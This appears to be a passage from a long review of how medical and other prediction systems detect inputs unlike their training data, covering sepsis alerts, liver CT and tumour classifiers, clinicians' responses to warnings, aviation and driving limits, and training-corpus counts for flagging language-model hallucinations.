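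Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested the model on 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive-care units at two American university health systems. In intensive care, the model labelled 24.6% to 27.8% of the hours without sepsis as indeterminate, compared with 12.4% to 13.9% of the hours with it. In the emergency departments, it did so for 13.6% to 16.1% of the hours without sepsis and 6.5% to 9.9% of the hours with it. In the median group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis received no prediction during any of their septic hours.

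These rejection rates are much higher than the 5% that an ordinary conformal test would allow, even at the hospital that supplied the training data. The main reason is that the developers selected the reference cases from the training data, based on how many measurements were missing and how well the network predicted them, instead of using a random held-out sample. An indeterminate label can therefore mean that the patient is unusual, that too many measurements are missing, or that the case is unlike those the network handled well. These may be sensible reasons to withhold a prediction, but the usual conformal guarantee no longer applies.

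Missing data may also help explain why the model rejected fewer hours with sepsis, since doctors usually order more tests for sicker patients. The way the developers selected the reference cases also contributed, because they used a measure that penalises missed sepsis more heavily than false alarms.

The researchers compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of input variables. In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the plain network. For a 20-bed unit, that means less than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency departments, the rates were 0.038 for COMPOSER and 0.172 for the plain network. COMPOSER also ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC in intensive care of 0.925, compared with 0.910 for the plain network.

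But the plain network lacked both the indeterminate label and the layer that discounts old measurements, which the developers designed to make the model work better across hospitals. If the rejected hours were no more likely than others to cause a false alarm, withholding predictions for them would have removed only about a quarter of the false alarms in intensive care, but the researchers found an 85% reduction. The label might have removed more if false alarms were concentrated in the rejected hours, but this comparison can't separate the label's effect from the effect of the other changes. A better test would compare the same network with and without the label and count how many of the rejected predictions would have been wrong.

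The paper also reports that 23.0% of the plain network's alarms in intensive care were correct, nearly the same share as for COMPOSER (24.3%). The 23.0% is hard to reconcile with the network's other figures. Sepsis was present in about 3% of the hours, and the network's specificity was 67%, so even if it had caught every case, only about 8% of its alarms could have been correct. The 23.0% and the specificity were presumably calculated in different ways, so it is unclear how much more trustworthy a COMPOSER alarm was.

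Even the false alarms were sometimes useful. About half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as an infection without organ failure or a need for mechanical ventilation, or who developed sepsis later than the model predicted.

COMPOSER also gave fewer false alarms than a commercial model from the software company Epic. In one intensive-care group, the rates were 0.029 and 0.132 per patient-hour, respectively. Epic has since updated its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but most institutions would still get many alerts, few of them correct.

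### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

The University of California San Diego deployed COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent alerts to nurses. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared the outcomes of 5,065 patients with sepsis who arrived before the alerts began with those of 1,152 who arrived during the first five months of use.

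After the alerts began, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends and the patients' characteristics predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts. The estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early treatments was also 5 points higher than expected.

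Much of the estimated fall in deaths depends on that statistical model. The death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that the death rate would have risen without the alerts. That prediction may be right, since the researchers adjusted for changes in patients and for seasonal effects, but they had no comparable department without alerts over the same period to check it against. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two sites, a hospital that mainly serves disadvantaged patients.

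Boussina and colleagues suggest that earlier antibiotics may explain the benefit. Nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. The project may also have made staff more alert to sepsis in general. The researchers did not study patients without sepsis, who might have received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm.

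Even if COMPOSER saved all 22 lives, the study can't show how many the indeterminate label saved, because it compared a department before and after it adopted the whole system. To isolate the label's effect, a hospital would have to use the same model and alerts with and without the label, ideally assigning patients or shifts at random. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, stresses that the benefit of such systems depends on who receives the alerts and what they do next.

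A later version of COMPOSER, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, handles unfamiliar cases and uncertain predictions separately. It still rejects unfamiliar cases, but when the predicted risk falls in an uncertain range, a language model looks for evidence of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a pulmonary embolism.

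### Liver scans with known failures

The clearest test of whether a warning detects wrong outputs is a study of a model that outlines the liver on CT scans. Doctors use such outlines to measure the liver and plan operations. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested a model already in use at a cancer centre in Texas, using one scan each from 400 of the centre's patients and 100 patients scanned at 69 other sites in seven countries. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of three readers thought it needed major corrections. The model failed on 13 of the centre's 400 scans and 5 of the 100 from other sites.

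The researchers compared six warning scores. Three used only the model's output: its highest class probability, a rescaled version of that probability, and a related quantity called energy. The other three used disagreement among five copies of the model, each trained with a different fifth of the training scans left out. One compared the copies' probabilities at each point in the scan, another measured how much the volumes inside their outlines overlapped, and the last, which the researchers introduced, measured how much of one outline's surface lay within 2 mm of another's.

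The researchers set the threshold for each score on a separate group of 400 scans, 52 of which were failures. On the internal test scans, the reported percentages correspond to the following approximate counts:

| Warning score | Failures caught (of 13) | False flags (of 387) | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest class probability | 7 | 77 | 0.64 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0.55 |
| Rescaled probability | 2 | 15 | 0.56 |
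| Disagreement in probabilities | 10 | 143 | 0.78 |
| Disagreement in volume | 11 | 89 | 0.91 |
| Disagreement in surface | 13 | 46 | 0.97 |

Surface disagreement caught all 13 failures with about 46 false flags, while the highest class probability caught 7 with about 77. About 22% of the flags from surface disagreement were correct, compared with 8% from the highest class probability. A reader using surface disagreement would have to check about 59 of the 400 scans to find the 13 failures, which seems manageable. The highest class probability likely did badly because an outline can miss part of one lobe even when the model is confident, and correct, about nearly every other point in the scan.

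On the external scans, surface disagreement caught all five failures and had an AUROC of 1.00, but it also flagged about 22 of the 95 good outlines because the threshold from the Texas scans was too low. The failures had the highest scores, so a higher threshold could have caught all five with few or no false flags. A hospital can therefore adopt a score that ranks its cases very well and still get many false alarms until it finds some failures of its own and uses them to adjust the threshold.

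There were only 18 failures, so even though all of them were caught, the 95% interval for the true sensitivity extends down to about 81%. The study reports an interval from 100% to 100% because it used the bootstrap, which can't produce a missed failure from a sample without one. Still, the difference between surface disagreement and the output-based scores is too large to be explained by chance.

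This study also shows that a scan's origin can be a poor guide to the quality of its outline. The external scans came from many more types of scanner, but readers gave their outlines nearly the same average rating as those of the internal scans (4.49 and 4.47 out of 5). A warning that flagged every external scan would have caught 5 failures and raised 95 false alarms. Disagreement among the copies worked better because it measures whether the outline would change with different training data. Many of the failures involved enlarged livers, large cysts or extensive tumours, which suggests that scarce training data contributed to the failures. But the study didn't count similar scans in the training data, so it can't confirm this.

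### Tumour samples outside the training data

Classifiers of tumour samples can fail in a different way, because a sample may belong to none of the types the classifier was trained to recognise. Zhang and colleagues built a lung cancer system that has to choose between two types of cancer. As foreign test samples, they used 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near lung tumours. These slides look fairly similar to the cancer slides, so they are harder to detect as foreign than unrelated images. They also connect unusual inputs directly to errors, because both possible diagnoses are wrong for normal tissue.

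The system uses a network designed to keep different images apart in its feature space, which reduces the risk that an unfamiliar image gets the features of a familiar one. It detected the normal slides with an AUROC of 0.960. When the researchers replaced the network with each of two foundation models trained on large and varied collections of pathology images, the AUROC rose to 0.983 and 0.993. This supports the idea that broader training helps a network detect differences that it would miss if trained on a narrow task.

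The best score depended on the network. For the original network, a score based on class probabilities did better than one based on the network's uncertainty. For one of the foundation models, the uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.854 for the probability score. The researchers used the better score for each network, so a hospital that had to choose in advance might not do as well.

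When half the slides showed normal tissue, the original network's conformal sets contained the right answer for only 47.7% of slides, against a target of 95%. We would expect this if the sets were right for 95% of the cancer slides and none of the normal ones. Removing 98% of the normal slides raised coverage to 93.1%, but the system also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. If only 1% of the slides were normal, just 7% of those rejected at the same threshold would be normal.

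Zhang and colleagues added a second safeguard to limit the harm from foreign slides that the detector misses. It enlarges the conformal sets when the detector is likely to miss more foreign slides. With both safeguards, coverage stayed close to 95% as the share of normal slides changed, although the system more often declined to choose between the two cancers.

They also tested the score on cancer slides from another collection, where the system could be right or wrong. When they rejected the slides with the highest scores, diagnostic accuracy on the rest rose, and stricter thresholds raised it further. This is better evidence that the system is more likely to misdiagnose unfamiliar slides, because the design of the test doesn't guarantee that result.

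Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, studied classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA. They trained one network on 832 sarcomas (tumours of bone and soft tissue) and used brain tumours as the foreign samples. They counted tumour types found in both collections as familiar, since a sample's origin alone should not make it suspicious. Their best method represents each tumour type as a direction in feature space and flags samples that don't point along any of these directions. Its AUROC was 0.976, hardly better than the 0.974 for distance to the nearest training samples. When they swapped the two collections, the figures were 0.957 and 0.951.

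The more useful part of the study tested 33 samples that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified. Their tumour types were not in its training data, but it had given 14 of them a score above 0.9, high enough to count as a confident diagnosis. The new method separated the 33 samples from familiar sarcomas with an average AUROC of 0.976. A laboratory could use such a warning to order further genetic tests before reporting a diagnosis. But because all 33 samples were of unfamiliar types, the result doesn't show whether the method would detect a misdiagnosed tumour whose type was in the classifier's training data.

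### Which cases the warnings catch

The warnings work best on inputs that clearly differ from the training data, such as a sample of the wrong tissue, a tumour type the classifier wasn't trained on or a record from a hospital with different practices. Density and distance scores can detect many of these inputs, but a model's confidence often can't. Disagreement between models trained on different data can also reveal failures on familiar kinds of input, as it did with the liver scans. It can't reveal mistakes that all the models make, though, and any two of the five liver models shared three quarters of their training scans.

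Patients who look ordinary in the recorded data are much harder to detect. In the test by Ulmer and colleagues, the models used only 14 measurements, including heart rate, temperature and blood glucose. If Nadia's were normal, her record would be indistinguishable from those of thousands of other patients, and even a perfect density estimate would show strong support for her prediction. The later version of COMPOSER also uses patients' other illnesses and medications, so her clotting disorder would at least appear in the data. But one rare diagnosis might have little effect on a distance that combines many other variables.

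It would also be hard to check whether a warning about Nadia was justified. Doctors can see when a liver outline is wrong, and further tests can correct a tumour diagnosis, but neither her death nor her survival would show whether a predicted risk of 12% was right.

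## How people respond to warnings, and practice in aviation and driving

If a calculator flagged Nadia's 12% as poorly supported, her doctor would still have to decide how much to raise or lower it. Researchers have studied decisions like this mainly with volunteers and written cases. This lets them choose when the model is wrong and who sees a warning.

### Messages that a case is unusual

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), researchers asked people online to price New York apartments with help from a simple regression model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the model's prices were more accurate on ordinary apartments than people who worked alone. But they were less accurate on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms,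 probably because the model's high price raised their estimates.

The last of the four experiments tested a warning on 800 people. Everyone priced two invented apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half of them also saw a red message saying that this combination was unusual and that they should take it into account. They priced both apartments further below the model's prices than the other half did, by about a third of a standard deviation, judging from the published test statistics. Without the message, people who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its bad prices than people who couldn't, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment. The message removed this difference.

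People can evidently use a warning, but this one was unusually helpful. It identified the feature that had caused the model's error, and it appeared only when the model was badly wrong. A distance score for Nadia would show only that she is far from the training patients. The apartments were also invented and had no true price, so the experiment can't show how accurate people were.

*Warnings and Endorsements* examines people's tendency to correct a model by similar amounts in ordinary and unusual cases, although unusual cases need larger corrections. Participants who faced a mixture of the two gave answers 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who faced only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35% on average, a message endorsing the ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and both together reduced it by 49%. If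 the mixture increased the distance by the same proportion in both experiments, people who saw both messages were still about 24% to 41% further off than people who faced only one kind of case.

Leaving people to notice on their own when a case is unfamiliar to a model would be risky. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites a study by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate.

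### When the system withholds its answer

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Software that could abstain would address this complaint. Estimates of the benefit of abstention usually assume that when a model gives no answer, doctors decide as well as they would have without a model.

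Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians. Each of them treated nine written cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, alone or in combination. The clinicians handled the first three cases without a model. In the other six, a model rated how likely each cause was. For 134 of the clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the ratings that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, about 89% of which were wrong. The other 125 saw every rating. The table shows the results for the conditions with such ratings:

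| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's rating | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing rating as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference. Everyone did the cases without a model first, so tiredness might explain part of the change, but it can't explain the difference between the two groups that used the model.

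Real warnings would be less accurate than this one, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide. Even an accurate warning helps much less if doctors often get the flagged cases wrong. In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 predictions, reviewing the flagged cases cut the total loss from 100 to 64, assuming doctors corrected all 90 failures they reviewed. If they corrected only 55% of them, the loss would be about 105, slightly worse than without the warnings.

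Part of the difficulty may be that some answers are hard to check. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily verify its output, for example by looking at a marked spot on a mammogram. A warning about a predicted risk of death gives the doctor nothing similar to look at.

Withholding an answer can also burden the patient. Lecture slides on *human AI interaction* describe a system that screened photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. When it couldn't grade a photograph, the patient had to travel to a specialist instead of waiting for someone to read the image.

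A system could instead show its doubtful answer together with an alternative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

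### False alarms and unflagged cases

Wrong advice without a warning can be very persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. But people also ignore good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. In other studies, it found that clinicians distrusted the system or dismissed its alerts.

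Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of showing uncertainty. Thirty pharmacists checked photographs of filled pill bottles against reference images, 100 with advice from an AI system and 100 without. The advice showed whether features such as colour and shape matched, and half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of the system's predicted probabilities. When the system wrongly approved a misfilled bottle, pharmacists with the histogram caught the mistake 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the others. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference is between 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

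There is more data on needless rejections. Pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected 5.9% of the bottles the system had correctly approved, compared with 0.8% for those who didn't see it. An average American community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, nearly all of them correctly. At those rates, its pharmacists would needlessly reject about 70 bottles a week with the histogram and 10 without it. The true number with the histogram would probably be lower, because about a quarter of the bottles in the experiment were misfilled, which gave pharmacists good reason to be suspicious.

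False alarms also caused errors. When the system wrongly advised rejecting a correct bottle, pharmacists accepted the bottle 86.2% of the time with the histogram and 81.2% without. Working alone, they accepted 94.6% of correct bottles.

People who get many false alarms may begin to ignore all alarms (alarm fatigue). These experiments can't show how quickly that happens, because the sessions were short and problems were common. Half of the cases that Jabbour and colleagues presented with a model included a potentially harmful rating. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), an experiment with 600 people, 12 of the 16 images each person labelled were artificially corrupted. In the hospital example, by contrast, staff would see eleven false alarms for every correct one, possibly for years. COMPOSER withheld its prediction so often in intensive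 care that staff would soon find the label routine if they saw it every time.

Warnings can also change how people treat cases that have no warning. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI system had drawn on spinal scans. When the display included the system's uncertainty, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took about 39 seconds per review instead of 45. The faster reviews are an improvement if the physicians looked less closely only at the accurate parts of an outline, but the trust and speed results don't show whether they missed more errors.

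A missing flag justifies some extra trust only if the detector works better than chance. In the hospital example, 1% of all predictions fail, but only 0.11% of the unflagged ones do. If the detector does no better than chance, as most did at recognising younger intensive-care patients, unflagged predictions fail as often as flagged ones. Explicitly endorsing predictions for ordinary-looking cases would then be worse than giving no message. It would also endorse predictions for patients like Nadia whenever their records looked ordinary.

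A general disclaimer doesn't tell people which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but neither generally made people better at judging when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after judging badly.

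### What to tell patients

Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction is "effectively based on X people with similar age, sex, and disease stage". If the description mentions only age and other illnesses, they expect a patient might ask, "but were any of them women?" They see this as a useful start to a conversation about who was represented in the data, though they have not tested the wording on patients.

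Effective sample size can't answer the patient's question. If a model leaves out sex, a woman gets the same effective sample size as a man with the same age and illnesses, even if everyone in the training data was a man. To answer her, the doctor would need a count of the women in the data. The suggested sentence also sounds like a headcount, so the patient with conditions A and B in the earlier example would hear that the data included 109 similar people when it included none.

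Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. Knowing the uncertainty might have led to different treatment, and the member called telling patients about it "ethically mandatory". The member also accepted that some patients would not want this information, and that it might not matter if only one treatment was available. The discussions involved only a few engaged groups, so they don't show how many patients would agree.

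The researchers want developers to calculate the uncertainty of every prediction but advise against showing it to every patient by default, partly because it might cause anxiety. An interval's meaning also depends on the patient. They imagine a man with a 0.5% predicted risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he were 85 and had several other illnesses, he might decide against a biopsy even if the risk were 10%, but if he were 40 and otherwise healthy, he might want more tests.

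### Operating limits in driving and aviation

Drivers and pilots usually have less time than doctors to consider a doubtful prediction. Engineers therefore specify in advance the conditions in which an automated system may operate. SAE International's standard for driving automation, J3016, calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can include the type of road, the weather, the speed and the time of day. When a car is about to leave its domain, a system at level 3 of the standard prompts the driver to take over. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without the driver's help.

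This domain serves a similar purpose to the applicability domain in chemistry, but engineers define it by operating conditions, which may not match what the training data covers. A car on a dry motorway in daylight may be well inside its domain and still encounter an overturned boat trailer unlike anything in its training images.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning therefore also asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the specified limits, in both range and distribution, while the system runs, and to alert users when they don't. A range check has the same weakness as the box that chemists draw around their training data. Checking the distribution requires a measure such as density or feature distance, with the same problems those measures have for images.

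False alarms are a greater problem when a monitor checks every frame from a camera. At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 raises 108 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require ten flagged frames in a row, but a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 10 metres in that time. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so one odd shadow might trigger all ten. And many flagged inputs would not have led to an error, as in the brightness test by Guérin and colleagues.

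### Medical device guidance and the EU AI Act

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, together with the Canadian and British regulators, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users which inputs are acceptable, what data they used for training and testing, and any known limitations. They should also monitor models in use. The principles are not binding, and they don't specifically call for a warning when a patient is unlike the training data.

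The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Their instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, and the systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The Act doesn't specifically require a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it does require providers to design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had confirmed in writing what a withheld rating meant and still missed more of the treatments that patients needed.

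## Counting relevant text in a language model's training corpus

The hospital models in the last few sections learned from tables and images, so judging their training support meant choosing a distance measure or refitting the model. A language model learns from text, so anyone with a copy of that text can count how often a subject appears in it. Reading trillions of words for every question would take far too long, so researchers build an index first.

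### Searching trillions of words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index that counts any sequence of tokens, however long. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words from that position onwards. For the text "the dog saw the dog run", the list is:

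| Rank | Position | Text from that position |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 5 | dog run |
| 2 | 2 | dog saw the dog run |
| 3 | 6 | run |
| 4 | 3 | saw the dog run |
| 5 | 4 | the dog run |
| 6 | 1 | the dog saw the dog run |

Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. Only the entries at ranks 5 and 6 begin with "the dog", so its count is 2. To find the first and last of these ranks, a program repeatedly halves the range it is searching. Each search takes about 40 halvings for a trillion tokens.

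The index takes up 7 bytes per token. For RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, one machine built the index in about two days using 10 TB of disk, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index can also find documents that contain two given phrases, so it can count how often two names appear together.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) shrank the index to 44% of the text's size by storing only some of the positions and recalculating the others when needed. Searches are slower, taking up to 25 seconds for a passage of 1,000 characters. They indexed 46 TB of text and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would take one machine 1,200 days, or 1,500 machines less than a day. They also found that up to 40% of the entries in one popular reading test appear in web crawls. A model's average score on such a test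 is weak evidence of its accuracy on subjects that the corpus hardly covers.

### Tracing an answer to matching documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of index to show people where the wording of an answer appears in the training data. It works for OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish all their training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

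Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true. Estimating which documents influenced an answer requires other methods, such as gradient-based attribution. Exact matching is also less reliable when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets (2026)* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method, because each new name interrupts the match.

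### Rare subjects and facts that appear once

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that language models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents mention the people, places and things the question is about. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) credit that study with showing that the relationship is causal. They point out that the study's counts relied on software that matches names to a catalogue and makes some mistakes.

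The pattern persists in later models. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the titles of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. They measured error as the share of all names on the true list or the model's list that did not appear on both. For papers with at most two citations, this error was above 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt required a list of names, so the models might have made fewer errors if they had been allowed to answer "I don't know".

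Kalai and Vempala gave a statistical reason for such errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their argument uses the Good–Turing method, which estimates how much a sample has missed. Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Ada's, three give Ben's, and there is one each for Cleo, Dev and Eva. If we take out one statement at random, the other nine still contain the same fact unless we happened to pick Cleo's, Dev's or Eva's. The chance of that is 3 in 10. In general, if $N_1$ of the facts appear exactly once among $n$ statements, the chance that the next statement gives a fact missing from the corpus is about

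$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

With only ten statements this is a rough estimate, but it becomes precise in a large corpus.

Suppose a model imitates this kind of text and is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur. About 30% of the birthdays it states must then be missing from the corpus. Each of these people has 365 possible birthdays, and nothing in the data favours the right one, so nearly all of that 30% will be false. A model that stated only the five birthdays in the corpus would avoid these errors, but it would no longer be calibrated, because real text would keep introducing new people. A model could also avoid the errors by declining to answer.

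The bound applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It doesn't apply to sums, because a model can learn to add. The bound also limits only the average error rate, so it can't identify which birthdays are false. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one reason to judge answers by the corpus instead of by the model's confidence, since even a well-calibrated model must make things up.

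### How well counts detect wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could use counts to identify wrong answers. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the models and their training text are public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of that text, leaving out the books for copyright reasons. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require recalling facts from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

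For each question, the researchers counted every sequence of one to five tokens, and also key phrases such as "Communist Manifesto". They also counted short sequences in the model's answer and the answer as a whole. On the two collections that test memory, the best counts for the question had an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, counts for the question were useless, as expected, since the model could read the answer in the passage. On all three collections, the probability that the model gave its own answer was a better sign than any count.

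On the memory questions, answers that appeared more often in the training corpus were more often right, up to a point. Very frequent answers were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases instead of real names. A high count can therefore mean that the model defaulted to a common phrase.

The researchers then trained small decision trees to separate right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for the larger model:

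| Questions | Cut-off on the answer's probability | Tree using that probability | Tree with counts added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are about one point. The gain on NQ-Open is larger, but these results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 13 points. In many of the errors that the counts helped to catch, the model had printed only "Q:" instead of an answer, which a one-line check would catch without an index of a trillion tokens. The trees in the last column also received the probability of the question's wording, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement.

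Longer phrases are more specific, but many never occur in the training corpus. In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences had a count of zero, including ordinary ones such as "asked king to send him". Almost every two-token sequence occurred. Choosing the phrase length involves a trade-off similar to choosing the radius in a neighbour count.

### Looking up facts when the count is low

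Min and colleagues used counts to decide when a language model should look something up. Systems that add retrieved documents to a model's prompt go by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Their system, QuCo-RAG, applies two rules:

1. Before the model answers, a program counts the entities in the question. If their average count in OLMo-2's training corpus is below 1,000, it retrieves documents from Wikipedia.
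2. After each sentence, a small language model picks out pairs of entities that the sentence links. If a pair never occurs within 1,000 tokens of each other anywhere in the corpus, the program retrieves documents and the model rewrites the sentence.

One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare in the training corpus, so the program retrieved documents, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. It then gave a made-up name for his mother, "Anna Żuławski". The corpus never mentioned her name and the director's together, so the program searched again, and the model gave the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

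On two collections of questions that need several steps like these, three sizes of OLMo-2 gave between 5 and 12 percentage points more correct answers with QuCo-RAG than with the best competing method. The next table compares it with no retrieval at all, for the smallest model on one of the collections:

| Average count of the question's entities | Questions | Right without retrieval | Right with QuCo-RAG | Gain in points |
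|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8% | 22.8% | 10.0 |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1% | 28.2% | 17.1 |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4% | 26.9% | 13.5 |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3% | 34.8% | 7.5 |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2% | 32.8% | 9.6 |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6% | 39.4% | 9.8 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 141 | 24.1% | 41.8% | 17.7 |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9% | 42.6% | 16.7 |

Without retrieval, the model did worst on questions about rare entities. But retrieval helped just as much on questions about common entities, so its benefit isn't specific to questions with little relevant training data.

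These figures also show how well the first rule would work as a warning. Without retrieval, the model got 801 of the 1,000 questions wrong. The rule flags 751 questions, of which the model got 614 wrong. Its sensitivity is 77%, but its specificity is only 31%. About 82% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 80% of all answers, so a flag adds almost no information. Ranking the questions by these groups gives an AUROC of about 0.60, the same as Zhang and colleagues found with other models and questions.

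The average can also be high when one of the entities is rare. If Nadia's doctor asked a chatbot about heart attacks in people with her clotting disorder, "heart attack" might have millions of mentions and the disorder a few hundred, so the average would be far above 1,000. Using the lowest count instead would fix this, although it made almost no difference to accuracy in the tests.

### Better answers and detection rates

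QuCo-RAG can improve answers without being good at detecting errors. Suppose a system flags all of a model's 100 answers, 40 of which are wrong, and the retrieved documents let the model correct 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, yet the flags have a specificity of zero. Part of QuCo-RAG's advantage may also come from better searches rather than better timing. For the film question, a competing system searched for the mother of a director whom the model had made up, while QuCo-RAG leaves the doubtful name out of its search.

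Min and colleagues measured how many false sentences their second rule missed. They took 200 wrong answers from each collection and used another language model, GPT-5.2, to mark the false sentences. The rule had flagged 52% of these in one collection and 47% in the other. Most of the missed sentences gave the wrong relationship between two entities that do occur together, such as calling a film's producer its director. The sample probably leaves out errors that the system had already caught and corrected, so the rule may catch a larger share of all errors.

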